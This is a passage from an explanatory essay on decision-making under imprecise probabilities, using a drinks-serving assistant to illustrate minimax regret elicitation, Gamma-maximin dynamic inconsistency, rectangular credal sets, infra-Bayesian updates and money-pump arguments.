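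Computation is the main obstacle, since finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard. To speed it up, Regan and Boutilier first list every policy that is best for at least one possible reward function. These are the E-admissible policies, though they use a different name. The rival policy that makes regret largest is always on this list. In problems with 64 states, the list averaged 10 policies when the reward function had four parameters and 6,116 when it had eight, and compiling it took about 5 seconds and about 22 hours respectively. The dementia system kept less than 5 per cent of its list in memory. It dropped the policies that each answer ruled out and added new ones while it waited for the next answer.

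All these simulated people knew their exact rewards and never made mistakes. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, allow for errors by putting a probability distribution over the person's preferences. Their robot shows a user two routes and asks which is better. It chooses pairs in which either route could plausibly be the user's favourite and mistaking one for the other would leave the user with a much worse route (a large regret). They compared this with a method that asks the question expected to reveal most about the user's preferences. In a task with 18 areas that users might want the robot to visit or avoid, the regret method found the best route in nearly every trial after five questions, while the other method still had a mean error of about 0.15 after eight. In a driving task, the regret method's questions were also easier to answer,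 because routes with a large regret between them are very different. Simulated users answered correctly 94 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent with the other method.

Regret can also guide an agent that has a single distribution. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a policy that is probably within a small margin of the best. Once the agent knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it may not need to learn by how much. *Asking Smarter Questions* instead directs questions at the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching conveyed poorly, and beats a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when questions are few. The set-based version adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. If a policy's largest regret is 0.1, no other policy can be better by more than 0.1 for any reward function in the set.

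But these methods can lose the distinction between indifference and indecision when a person hesitates. Regan and Boutilier suggest in a footnote that an agent can handle "indifference", for which their example is the answer "I'm not sure", by moving both ends of the range close to the number it asked about. That is reasonable if the person finds the two sides nearly equal, but if they have no idea, the agent records one of its most precise answers from someone who gave it no information.

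The same issue arises in decisions about who receives a donor heart. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after surgery and fairness. About 40 questions per person produced weights for each goal, and a policy optimised for the combined weights achieved 95 per cent of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. The model also allows a third answer, that two outcomes are about equally good, and treats this answer as evidence that their weighted totals nearly match. As with ties in the training data for language models, a respondent who picks it because she can't weigh deaths against fairness gets the same weights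 as one who finds the two outcomes equally good.

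## Why does a Gamma-maximin agent abandon its own plans?

The drinks example has so far involved a single choice, but in many tasks the assistant makes a plan, learns something and then acts. A Gamma-maximin agent may no longer want to follow its plan after learning something, even though it knew when planning that it might learn it. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

### A closed box

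Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, puts tea in a box if it lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, and closes the lid. The toss is independent of the guest's preference. The probability *p* that she is a tea-lover lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The assistant can serve her the drink in the box or water, which is still worth 0.4. It will look inside the box before it serves anything, so its plan has to cover both tea and coffee.

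| If the box holds tea | If it holds coffee | Expected utility | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the box | Give the box | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give the box | Serve water | 0.2 + 0.5*p* | 0.325 |
| Serve water | Give the box | 0.7 − 0.5*p* | 0.325 |
| Serve water | Serve water | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gamma-maximin picks the first plan. Like the earlier coin flip between tea and coffee, this plan gives the guest the right drink half the time whatever her taste.

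The assistant looks inside the box and sees tea. It has learned nothing about the guest, so *p* still lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the tea might be worth as little as 0.25 to her. Water is worth 0.4, so Gamma-maximin now picks water. If the box holds coffee, the chance that coffee suits her is 1 − *p*, which has the same range, so the assistant again picks water. Either way, it carries out the last plan in the table, which is worse than the first by 0.1 at every value of *p*.

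An agent with a single probability doesn't do this. If it puts *p* at 0.3, it plans from the start to give the box only if the box holds coffee. That plan has an expected utility of 0.55, and the agent still wants to follow it after looking.

A Gamma-maximin assistant that can toss a coin to choose between the two drinks might never serve either. It prefers tossing the coin to serving either drink directly, and after the coin lands, it still prefers to toss again. If another toss has no drawback, it keeps tossing.

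### Why looking makes the assistant less sure

Before the assistant looks, the probability that the box suits the guest is exactly 0.5. Whichever drink it finds inside, the probability is then anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. When a probability interval becomes wider whatever the agent observes, this is called dilation.

If *p* is 0.7, finding tea makes it more likely that the box matches the guest, and if *p* is 0.3, it makes a match less likely. The assistant doesn't know which, so seeing tea leaves it unsure of the odds of a match, which it knew before. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) retells a more extreme example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability of heads on the second toss is one half until the agent sees the first result, and then it could be anything from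 0 to 1.

Grünwald and Halpern consider dilation quite reasonable in such cases, and it seems reasonable for the box too. If an assistant is holding tea and doesn't know whether the guest likes tea, it really doesn't know whether it has the right drink.

Dilation doesn't always upset a plan. If *p* lay between 0.41 and 0.59, looking would still widen the interval, but the box would remain better than water. The plan fails when the wider interval reaches below 0.4 and the agent judges each action by its worst case. The worst *p* is 0.25 if the box holds tea and 0.75 if it holds coffee, and no single *p* is the worst in both cases:

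$$\min_p\left[\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)\right]=0.5\qquad\text{but}\qquad \tfrac12\min_p p+\tfrac12\min_p(1-p)=0.25$$

### Two opponents

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict as a game against a bookie who picks the distribution. In one version, the bookie picks before anyone observes anything. The agent then does best to follow the plan that looks best in advance, which sometimes means ignoring the observation. In the other version, the bookie picks after seeing the observation, and the agent does best to update every distribution and then apply the worst-case rule. With a single distribution, the bookie has no choice, so the two games are the same. With several, an agent that plans for the first game but acts as if it were playing the second can end up abandoning its plan.

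The first game is a better model of the guest, because her taste was settled before the assistant lifted the lid and nobody adjusts it in response to what is inside. If the assistant serves a thousand guests from boxes filled in this way, switching to water lowers the average guest's utility by 0.1, whatever share of them love tea. This loss is the reply to someone who could object that, once the assistant sees tea, what would have happened with coffee no longer matters, and tea might suit this guest only a quarter of the time.

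An assistant that ignores the contents can also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance. An assistant that always gives the box a 0.5 chance of suiting the guest is calibrated because half of all boxes do suit. Ignoring observations would still be a poor habit in general, since most of them provide some information about the guest. Grünwald and Halpern also use a version of the Monty Hall problem to show that the best plan is sometimes not equivalent to updating on the observation or on any coarser description of it.

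An ordinary request can cause the same conflict as the boxes filled by coin toss. Recall the assistant that starts with the vacuous credal set and serves guests who name the wrong drink one time in ten. When a guest asks for tea, its interval for *p* stays at [0, 1], so Gamma-maximin serves water. Before she speaks, however, the plan "serve whatever she asks for" gives her the right drink with probability 0.9, whether she loves tea or coffee, so its lower expectation is 0.9, against 0.4 for water. The assistant would therefore plan to follow her request and, on hearing it, pour water instead. Belief inertia, the failure of the interval to move, prevents the agent from serving her well here only because the agent decides afresh after updating.

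### Keeping to the plan

The simplest fix is for the agent to choose a complete plan at the start and carry it out. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call such an agent resolute. A resolute assistant gives the guest the box, and the tea she asks for. People find it hard to commit to a plan like this, but a developer can have a program compute its plan once and never reconsider it.

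One drawback of resoluteness is the computation needed to compare whole plans. With three drinks and ten possible observations, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, plans. Kikuti and colleagues reject resoluteness partly for this reason. They also object that a resolute agent's later choices no longer reveal any preference it has at the time.

A plan also covers only what the assistant foresaw. Suppose the guest sees the tea and says the smell makes her ill. If the plan didn't cover that remark, an assistant that never reconsiders will serve the tea anyway. A sensible commitment must therefore let the assistant reconsider its plan when it gets unforeseen evidence, and the developer has to specify what counts as unforeseen.

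*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the agent to its plan by changing how it updates its beliefs. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, chosen so that the original plan is still best. If the assistant sees tea, it can keep the values of *p* from 0.4 to 0.75, because the tea is at least as good as water at all of them. If it sees coffee, it can keep the values from 0.25 to 0.6. In both cases it gives the guest the box, as planned.

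Under this repair, the assistant's beliefs about the guest depend on the coin and on the quality of the water. If water were worth 0.45, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.55, even though nobody had learned anything more about her taste. Hanany and Klibanoff show that consistency requires this kind of dependence. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, 40 of 120 balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown numbers. The agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, then chooses between betting on black, betting on red and a hedge that pays 19/36 in either case. To keep to its plan, the agent has to put the probability of black at 19/36 or more if yellow would have paid nothing, but at 17/36 or less if yellow would have paid 1, so no belief fits both problems.

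This is a serious drawback for an agent that serves people. A developer who reads an interval from 0.4 to 0.75 would conclude that the assistant had evidence the guest leans towards tea, when it had only seen the result of a coin toss.

### Planning around the later choice

A second fix is for the agent to predict what it will want later and plan accordingly. Kikuti and colleagues call such an agent "sophisticated" and call one that ignores its later choices "myopic".

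To see how these agents differ, suppose the assistant can either hand over the box closed or open it and warm the drink before serving it. Warming the drink adds 0.05 to the guest's utility whatever her taste. The plan to open the box, warm the drink and serve it has an expected utility of 0.55 at every *p*. But once the box is open, the warm drink has a lower expectation of 0.3, and an assistant that chooses again at that point will prefer water.

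| Agent | What it does | Expected utility at every *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Opens the box, warms the drink and serves it | 0.55 |
| Sophisticated | Hands over the closed box | 0.5 |
| Myopic | Opens the box, then serves water | 0.4 |

The sophisticated assistant never abandons a plan, because it adopts only plans that it will carry out. But it passes up a plan that is better for the guest under every distribution in its set, and it may give up some utility to avoid looking. Foresight also doesn't help when the assistant can't avoid looking, for example because the box has a glass lid. The assistant then correctly predicts that it will serve water, but it still does so.

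Kikuti and colleagues nevertheless prefer foresight to commitment, because an agent with limited resources can't search all its plans at the start. They illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Teddy Seidenfeld, which uses the same interval for *p* and a fair coin. In this example, Gamma-maximin discards, at each later stage, the actions that make up the plan that was best at the start.

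### Making the set rectangular

Economists often change the credal set instead, so that the conflict can't arise. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set rectangular if recombining its distributions always gives another distribution in the set. A recombined distribution takes the probabilities of what the agent will observe from one distribution in the set, and what the agent would believe after each observation from any others.

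The assistant's set for the box is not rectangular. To make it so, one has to let the assistant use one value of *p* if it finds tea and a different value, *p*′, if it finds coffee. The probability that the box suits the guest is then

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p')$$

which is only 0.25 when *p* is 0.25 and *p*′ is 0.75. The lower expectation of giving the box therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 before the assistant has looked at anything. The other three plans keep the values in the first table. The assistant plans to serve water, looks inside and serves water.

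To become consistent, the assistant has had to add distributions in which the guest's fixed taste varies with the contents of the box, even though it knows that a fair coin decided those contents. In the worst of these distributions, she probably loves coffee if the box holds tea and probably loves tea if it holds coffee. As a result, she gets 0.4, where the original plan would have given her 0.5.

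Making the set of distributions rectangular has a worse result for the guest who asks for tea. It adds a distribution under which everyone who asks for tea loves coffee and everyone who asks for coffee loves tea. The lower expectation of following requests is then 0, so the assistant plans from the start to ignore them and serve water.

Suppose an agent follows the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms at every stage and considers every observation possible. Epstein and Schneider prove that its preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this result by letting later preferences depend on the earlier plan, which Epstein and Schneider's axioms forbid.

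Requiring a rectangular set of beliefs also has a drawback in Ellsberg's urn, as Epstein and Schneider acknowledge. Their urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue. Someone draws a ball, and the agent will learn whether it is green before the bet is settled. At the start, a bet on "not red" wins with probability exactly 2/3 and one on "not blue" with probability at least 1/2, so the agent prefers "not red". If it learns that the ball isn't green, it switches to "not blue", which now wins with probability at least 0.4, compared with at least 1/3 for "not red". In the smallest rectangular set that contains these beliefs, the probability of red runs from 0.2 to about 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lower expectation of "not red" falls to about 0.44, while that of "not blue" is still 1/2, so the agent prefers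 "not blue" from the beginning. It no longer has the preference for "not red" that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory was meant to allow.

Epstein and Schneider reply that an agent can keep two sets of probabilities, one containing those it considers possible and a larger one it uses to make choices. An assistant that did this would keep an accurate record of what it knows about the guest, but she would still get water.

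Rectangular sets make more sense when nothing connects one stage to the next. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step. The probability of going up lies somewhere in an interval and may differ from step to step. This might describe a guest whose moods change from day to day for reasons the assistant can't trace, but not one with a settled taste.

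Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the assistant learned the guest's taste first and the contents of the box second, its original set would already be rectangular, because the coin has even odds whatever her taste. An assistant that can choose what to find out first would need a different set for each order.

### Planning for a reward that is fixed but unknown

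A planning program may make this change without anyone choosing it. Robust planning methods look for the policy with the best worst case in a Markov decision process, and most work backwards one state at a time. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which the agent knows how the world works but not the reward function, which may come from human feedback. The paper proves that if the set of possible rewards isn't rectangular, the usual backward calculation gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

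The box fits this description because giving it is worth *p* in the state where it holds tea and 1 − *p* in the state where it holds coffee, so the two rewards always sum to 1. The backward calculation handles each state separately, so it allows both rewards to be 0.25 at once. A developer who starts with the right set and runs a standard solver will therefore get an assistant that serves water. The more states a single unknown taste affects, the larger the rectangular set can be compared with the real one. Gadot and colleagues warn that a self-driving car that plans this way may be too cautious to approach its destination.

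Their alternative looks at the whole policy at once. They assume that the true reward function lies within a distance α of a best guess, measured over all states and actions together. If *d* lists the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action, its worst-case average reward is

$$\text{reward under the best guess}\;-\;\alpha\,\lVert d\rVert$$

where the last factor measures how concentrated the policy's time is. With ordinary straight-line distance and α = 0.2, a policy that always does the same thing in the same state loses 0.2, and one that divides its time equally among four combinations loses 0.1. If each of the four rewards could be off by 0.2 independently, both policies would lose 0.2. The coupled version therefore rewards hedging, as the closed box does. In the experiments by Gadot and colleagues, policies trained this way were robust and less conservative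 than those trained with rectangular sets.

These problems are easier to solve when only the reward is unknown, as for an assistant that understands kettles and boxes but not what its guest wants. With uncertain transitions between states, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that planning takes polynomial time for rectangular sets with flat sides but is NP-hard for non-rectangular ones, even though the sets that make the best statistical use of data often aren't rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also treats uncertain transitions as much harder than uncertain rewards. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that the equation behind the backward calculation typically fails without rectangularity.

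These methods still don't make the agent consistent. They find the policy with the best worst case from the starting point, but an agent that solved the problem again halfway through could get a different answer. They make it practical to compute a plan for a fixed taste, but the agent has to commit to that plan.

### Carrying forward what might have happened

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that researchers in AI safety developed, changes the update instead. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present it chiefly as a remedy for a different problem, which arises when the true environment isn't among the hypotheses an agent can consider. The agent still judges each policy by its worst case over a set. But each member of the set is now a probability distribution μ with two extra numbers, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and it values a policy with return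 *f* at

$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b$$

Suppose the agent observes an event, and *L* is 1 where the event happened and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary update discards everything outside the event. The infra-Bayesian update adds the value of the discarded part to the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr)$$

Here *g* is the return the agent would have had in the cases it has now ruled out. The agent then shifts and rescales all the values in the same way, which leaves their order unchanged.

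In the box example, each *p* starts with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. When the assistant sees tea, it can rule out the coffee branch. It had planned to give the box in that branch too, which would have contributed 0.5(1 − *p*), so this amount becomes the offset for that *p*.

| Action after seeing tea | Value from the tea branch | Offset | Total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the box | 0.5*p* | 0.5(1 − *p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
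| Serve water | 0.2 | 0.5(1 − *p*) | 0.7 − 0.5*p* | 0.325 |

The assistant gives the guest the tea, as planned. The totals match those of the first and third plans in the table at the start because the update only moves value from one term to another. Every plan that does the same thing in the coffee branch keeps its original worst case. The same accounting leads the assistant with the vacuous set to serve tea to a guest who asks for it, with a lowest total of 0.9.

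The offset restores consistency as long as *g* records the plan the agent chose. If the assistant had instead recorded that it would serve water on finding coffee, the offset would be 0.2 for every *p*. Giving the tea would then have a lowest total of 0.325 and serving water one of 0.4, so the assistant would serve water. The update therefore depends on the plan, as Hanany and Klibanoff's does. But it keeps every value of *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, so a developer can still see that the assistant knows little about the guest's taste.

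The infra-Bayesian assistant behaves like a resolute one here and gives the guest no more utility. Its advantage is that it can recalculate at every step and still agree with its plan, though this requires keeping a separate offset for each distribution. It also serves the tea for an odd reason, namely that it would have served coffee if the coin had landed the other way. Anyone who thinks only the drink in front of the guest should matter will regard this as a defect.

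### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In most of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. As a check, they gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single distribution, and its results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

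In one test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process reset both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm and risked averaging only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the possibilities would also have chosen the second arm.

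Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize. Given the pay-offs and the predictor's accuracy, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. With prizes of 10 and 1, the best policy was to leave the smaller prize whenever the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time.

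In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70 per cent arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents started with either a 99 per cent or a 1 per cent probability that the world was risky. Regret here is the expected reward an agent lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

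| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent that had been told the odds, and far better than one that had been badly misled. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

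The misled agent was easy to beat. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm if it gave a risky world a probability above 4 per cent. An agent that gave a risky world a probability of 50 per cent would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The result therefore shows how much regret a confident and wrong prior can cause, but it gives little reason to prefer a set of priors to a single, moderately cautious one.

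The agents in the slot-machine tests didn't know how often an arm would pay or whether it was trapped, but they saw each reward as it came and never had to work out what a person wanted. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knew its whole environment from the start, so it had nothing to learn. None of the problems had several stages, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step planning to later work. They have yet to test an agent that makes a plan for a person with unknown tastes, hears her ask for tea and has to decide whether to pour it.

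## Can choices that maximality and E-admissibility allow add up to a loss?

Maximality and E-admissibility often allow an assistant to choose any of several actions. A series of permitted choices can leave the guest worse off, whatever her taste, than another series the assistant could have chosen.

### Two stocking offers

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the best-known example, which uses two bets on a claim such as rain tomorrow and adapts easily to drinks. Suppose a supplier offers to stock the kitchen with coffee for the guest's stay. This gains her 15 points if she is a coffee-lover and loses her 10 if she is a tea-lover. The supplier then immediately offers to stock tea, which gains her 15 points if she is a tea-lover and loses her 10 if she is a coffee-lover. The assistant knows from the start that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing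 about her between them. The probability *p* that she is a tea-lover again lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Offers accepted | Expected gain | Range | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | *p* is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Coffee only | 15 − 25*p* | −3.75 to 8.75 | *p* is at most 0.4 |
| Tea only | 25*p* − 10 | −3.75 to 8.75 | *p* is at least 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Never |

Taken alone, each offer might be better or worse than nothing, so both rules allow the assistant to refuse it. The assistant can refuse coffee, then refuse tea, and end with 0 when accepting both would have gained 5 for certain. An agent with a single probability always accepts at least one offer, because it accepts coffee if *p* is below 0.6 and tea if *p* is above 0.4.

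If the gains are 10 and the losses 15, the assistant can even lose points for certain. The expected value of each offer then ranges from −8.75 to 3.75, so both rules allow the assistant to accept each offer, but accepting both offers loses 5 points.

Such losses come only from choices that the rules allow but don't require. Schervish and colleagues consider bets that a rule requires an agent to take when the only alternative is not betting. They prove that under maximality, E-admissibility or Gamma-maximin, no finite collection of these bets can lose for certain. If the bets' total payoff were negative in every state, it would have a negative expected value at any *p*. At least one bet would then have a negative expected value at that *p*, and none of the three rules would require it.

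Elga argues that any rational agent would accept at least one of the two offers, and concludes that rational agents must have exact probabilities. An agent could avoid the loss by acting on the midpoint of its interval, here 0.5. Elga replies that if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it would be strange if that evidence fixed an exact price for every bet.

*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) corrects the original paper, which listed Gamma-maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Once a Gamma-maximin assistant has accepted coffee, accepting tea guarantees 5, while refusing it risks losing 3.75. If the assistant had refused coffee, it would also refuse tea. An assistant that looks ahead therefore treats the coffee offer as a choice between 5 and 0, so it accepts both bets.

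### The closed box again

The closed box is the same problem on another scale. Accepting an offer corresponds to giving the guest the box if it holds that drink, and refusing corresponds to serving water. Dividing the gains in the table by 50 and adding 0.4 gives the expected utilities of the four plans for the box.

Before the assistant looks, both rules therefore allow three plans and exclude only "serve water whatever is inside", which is worse than always giving the box. Looking widens the range of what the drink might be worth to her, so both rules then allow either that drink or water. The assistant may then serve water whatever is inside, even though both rules excluded that plan before it looked.

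At that point Gamma-maximin requires the assistant to serve water, whereas maximality and E-admissibility only permit it. An assistant that uses either of the latter two rules can carry out its plan without breaking the rule. If it departs from the plan, the mistake is hard to spot, because serving water on seeing tea is also part of an acceptable plan, which is to give the box only if it holds coffee. To detect the mistake, an observer would have to see what the assistant does with both kinds of box, whereas with the stocking offers it is enough to observe one guest.

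Gamma-maximin gets the full 5 from the offers but abandons its plan for the box, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. With the offers, the coffee it has accepted stays in the kitchen, so adding tea covers the risk that she dislikes coffee. When the box turns out to hold tea, the coffee it might have held can no longer offset the risk that she dislikes tea.

### Give up the ranking or give up independence?

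An agent with a credal set can rank all its actions and give up the independence axiom, as under Gamma-maximin, or keep independence and leave some actions unranked. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that leaving actions unranked is safer when decisions come in sequence. Schervish and colleagues, including Seidenfeld, repeat the claim that theories without independence "suffer from sequential incoherence".

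To see why independence matters, take two plans that differ only in whether the agent does *a* or *b* after observing *o*. Under every distribution *p* in the set,

$$E_p(\text{plan with }a)-E_p(\text{plan with }b)=p(o)\,\bigl[E_p(a\mid o)-E_p(b\mid o)\bigr]$$

If every distribution gives the observation some chance, the two differences always have the same sign. So if an action is better under every distribution after the observation, the plan that includes it was already better under every distribution beforehand. And if a plan is best under some distribution, its remaining steps are still best once that distribution is updated on the observation. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore never force an agent to drop a plan they allowed, although Gamma-maximin can, as it does with the box.

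This argument shows only that the agent is allowed to keep its plan. An agent that uses E-admissibility carelessly can still miss the 5 points from the stocking offers, while a Gamma-maximin agent with foresight collects them.

Negative dominance is the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom, and takes the result as a reason to reject independence.

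The guest torn between sleep and wakefulness illustrates the conflict. Tossing a coin between tea and coffee averages 0.5 on both of her scales, so it beats water, which scores 0.4 on both. But she doesn't prefer either drink to water. Giving the box is likewise better than giving water until the assistant sees what is inside.

How much this matters depends on why the drinks are unranked. If the assistant doesn't know its guests' tastes, flipping the coin gives half of them the right drink, and the average of 0.5 is a real improvement on 0.4. If a guest is herself torn between the drinks, she gets a single drink that she can't compare with water, so it is less clear that the coin flip benefits her.

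### Swapping tea for tea

Incomplete preferences can lead to a loss even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the torn guest has tea with a biscuit that adds 0.1 on both of her scales. A trader offers to swap them for coffee, and since she can't compare the two options, she agrees. The trader then offers plain tea for the coffee, and she agrees again. She now has her original tea without the biscuit. An assistant choosing for an unknown guest could make the same two swaps, because maximality and E-admissibility allow each of them.

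A money pump is a series of trades that takes something from an agent for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, classes this one as non-forcing because the guest is free to keep the coffee, which makes it a poor way to exploit anyone. But Gustafsson argues that making both swaps is irrational, and that the mistake must be giving up the tea with a biscuit. By the second swap, the biscuit is already gone and she considers plain tea no worse than coffee. A rational agent should therefore not give up an option if doing so might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't lead to anything it prefers.

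Gustafsson then shows that an agent that takes this precaution can be forced into a loss. In the drinks example, the guest makes up to four decisions, and accepting an offer ends the series.

| Decision | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea with one biscuit | Go to decision 2 |
| 2 | Plain tea | Go to decision 3 |
| 3 | Coffee with a biscuit | Go to decision 4 |
| 4 | Plain coffee | Tea with two biscuits |

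At decision 4 she might take plain coffee, so at decision 3 the precaution makes her accept coffee with a biscuit. Decision 2 is then effectively a choice between plain tea and coffee with a biscuit, and she might take either. Because she might end up with plain tea, the precaution makes her accept tea with one biscuit at decision 1. She could have had two biscuits by declining every time.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. One could equally reject the precaution, which is not part of maximality or E-admissibility. If the guest can count on herself to take the two biscuits at the end, she has no reason to settle for one at the start.

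### Choosing a whole plan

An assistant can avoid all these losses by applying its rule to whole plans and then carrying out one that the rule allows. Refusing both offers, always serving water and ending up with plain tea are each worse than another available plan at every *p*, so maximality and E-admissibility exclude them at the start.

For these two rules, the assistant can find the acceptable plans by working backwards through a decision tree, a diagram of its possible choices and observations. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, and later Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho give algorithms for this:

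1. Apply the rule at the last decisions and keep every action it allows.
2. Where an observation could lead to several decisions, form every combination of the actions kept there.
3. Move back one decision and apply the rule to those combinations.
4. Repeat until the start of the tree.

In the box example, water and the drink in the box both remain options, whether the box holds tea or coffee. These choices combine into four plans, and the last step removes "always serve water". Gamma-maximin would have discarded the tea or coffee before that step. Kikuti and colleagues found that interval dominance can also discard an action too early.

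Keeping every allowed action makes the number of combinations grow quickly. For example, three later decisions with two allowed actions each give eight combinations. The calculations are also harder if the coin's odds are uncertain. Kikuti and colleagues work through a tree with the same range for *p* and a probability *q* between 0.4 and 0.5 for the coin. If *q* is the probability that the box holds tea, giving the box is worth *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Ordinary linear programming can't find the range of this value because the formula multiplies two unknowns. With these ranges for *p* and *q*, the value runs from 0.45 to 0.55, which is still better than water.

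The later paper shows how to return to linear programs when the limits on each chance event are separate from the limits on the others. This shortcut is risky when a guest has a settled taste. If the assistant sets separate limits on *p* for boxes that hold tea and for boxes that hold coffee, it gets the rectangular set again, and both rules then allow "always serve water".

Besides having a correct list of plans, the assistant must remember which one it is following. "Tea only" is an acceptable plan for the stocking offers, so the assistant may refuse coffee. If it then treats the tea offer as a new decision, it may refuse that too.

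Elga objects to any requirement to follow the plan, and considers a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a superstition. An assistant that never received the coffee offer would face the same tea offer with the same beliefs and the same stakes, so if that assistant may rationally refuse, so may this one.

This objection has force as a claim about rationality, but a developer is choosing a procedure, and having the assistant remember its plan protects the guest from a certain loss. Maximality and E-admissibility both already allow the assistant to accept the tea offer, so the plan only settles a choice they left open. By contrast, a Gamma-maximin assistant that sticks to its plan for the box has to give the guest tea even though its rule, applied anew at that point, requires water.

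Other replies dispute the standard. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that the case against them assumes too much. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* concludes more narrowly that at least one theory with sets of probabilities, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

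### Letting past choices restrict later ones

One proposal is that the assistant should instead narrow its beliefs to fit what it has already done. Refusing the coffee offer makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6, so after refusing, the assistant drops every lower value. The tea offer is then worth at least 5, so the assistant accepts it. Elga compares this to becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a poncho. The assistant would have a record suggesting that the guest probably loves tea, although it had learned nothing about her.

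A better proposal leaves the agent's beliefs alone and restricts its actions, so that it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up tea with a biscuit for coffee, it would refuse to swap the coffee for plain tea. Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments prove nothing without substantive assumptions, and he thinks a crucial assumption in the argument for complete preferences is probably false. That argument has to assume that agents won't follow such a policy.

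The policy can harm the guest if the assistant applies it rigidly. Suppose she says after the first swap that she can't stand coffee. Plain tea is now clearly better than coffee, but the policy forbids it because the assistant once turned down something better. Past choices should therefore only break ties between actions that are still acceptable.

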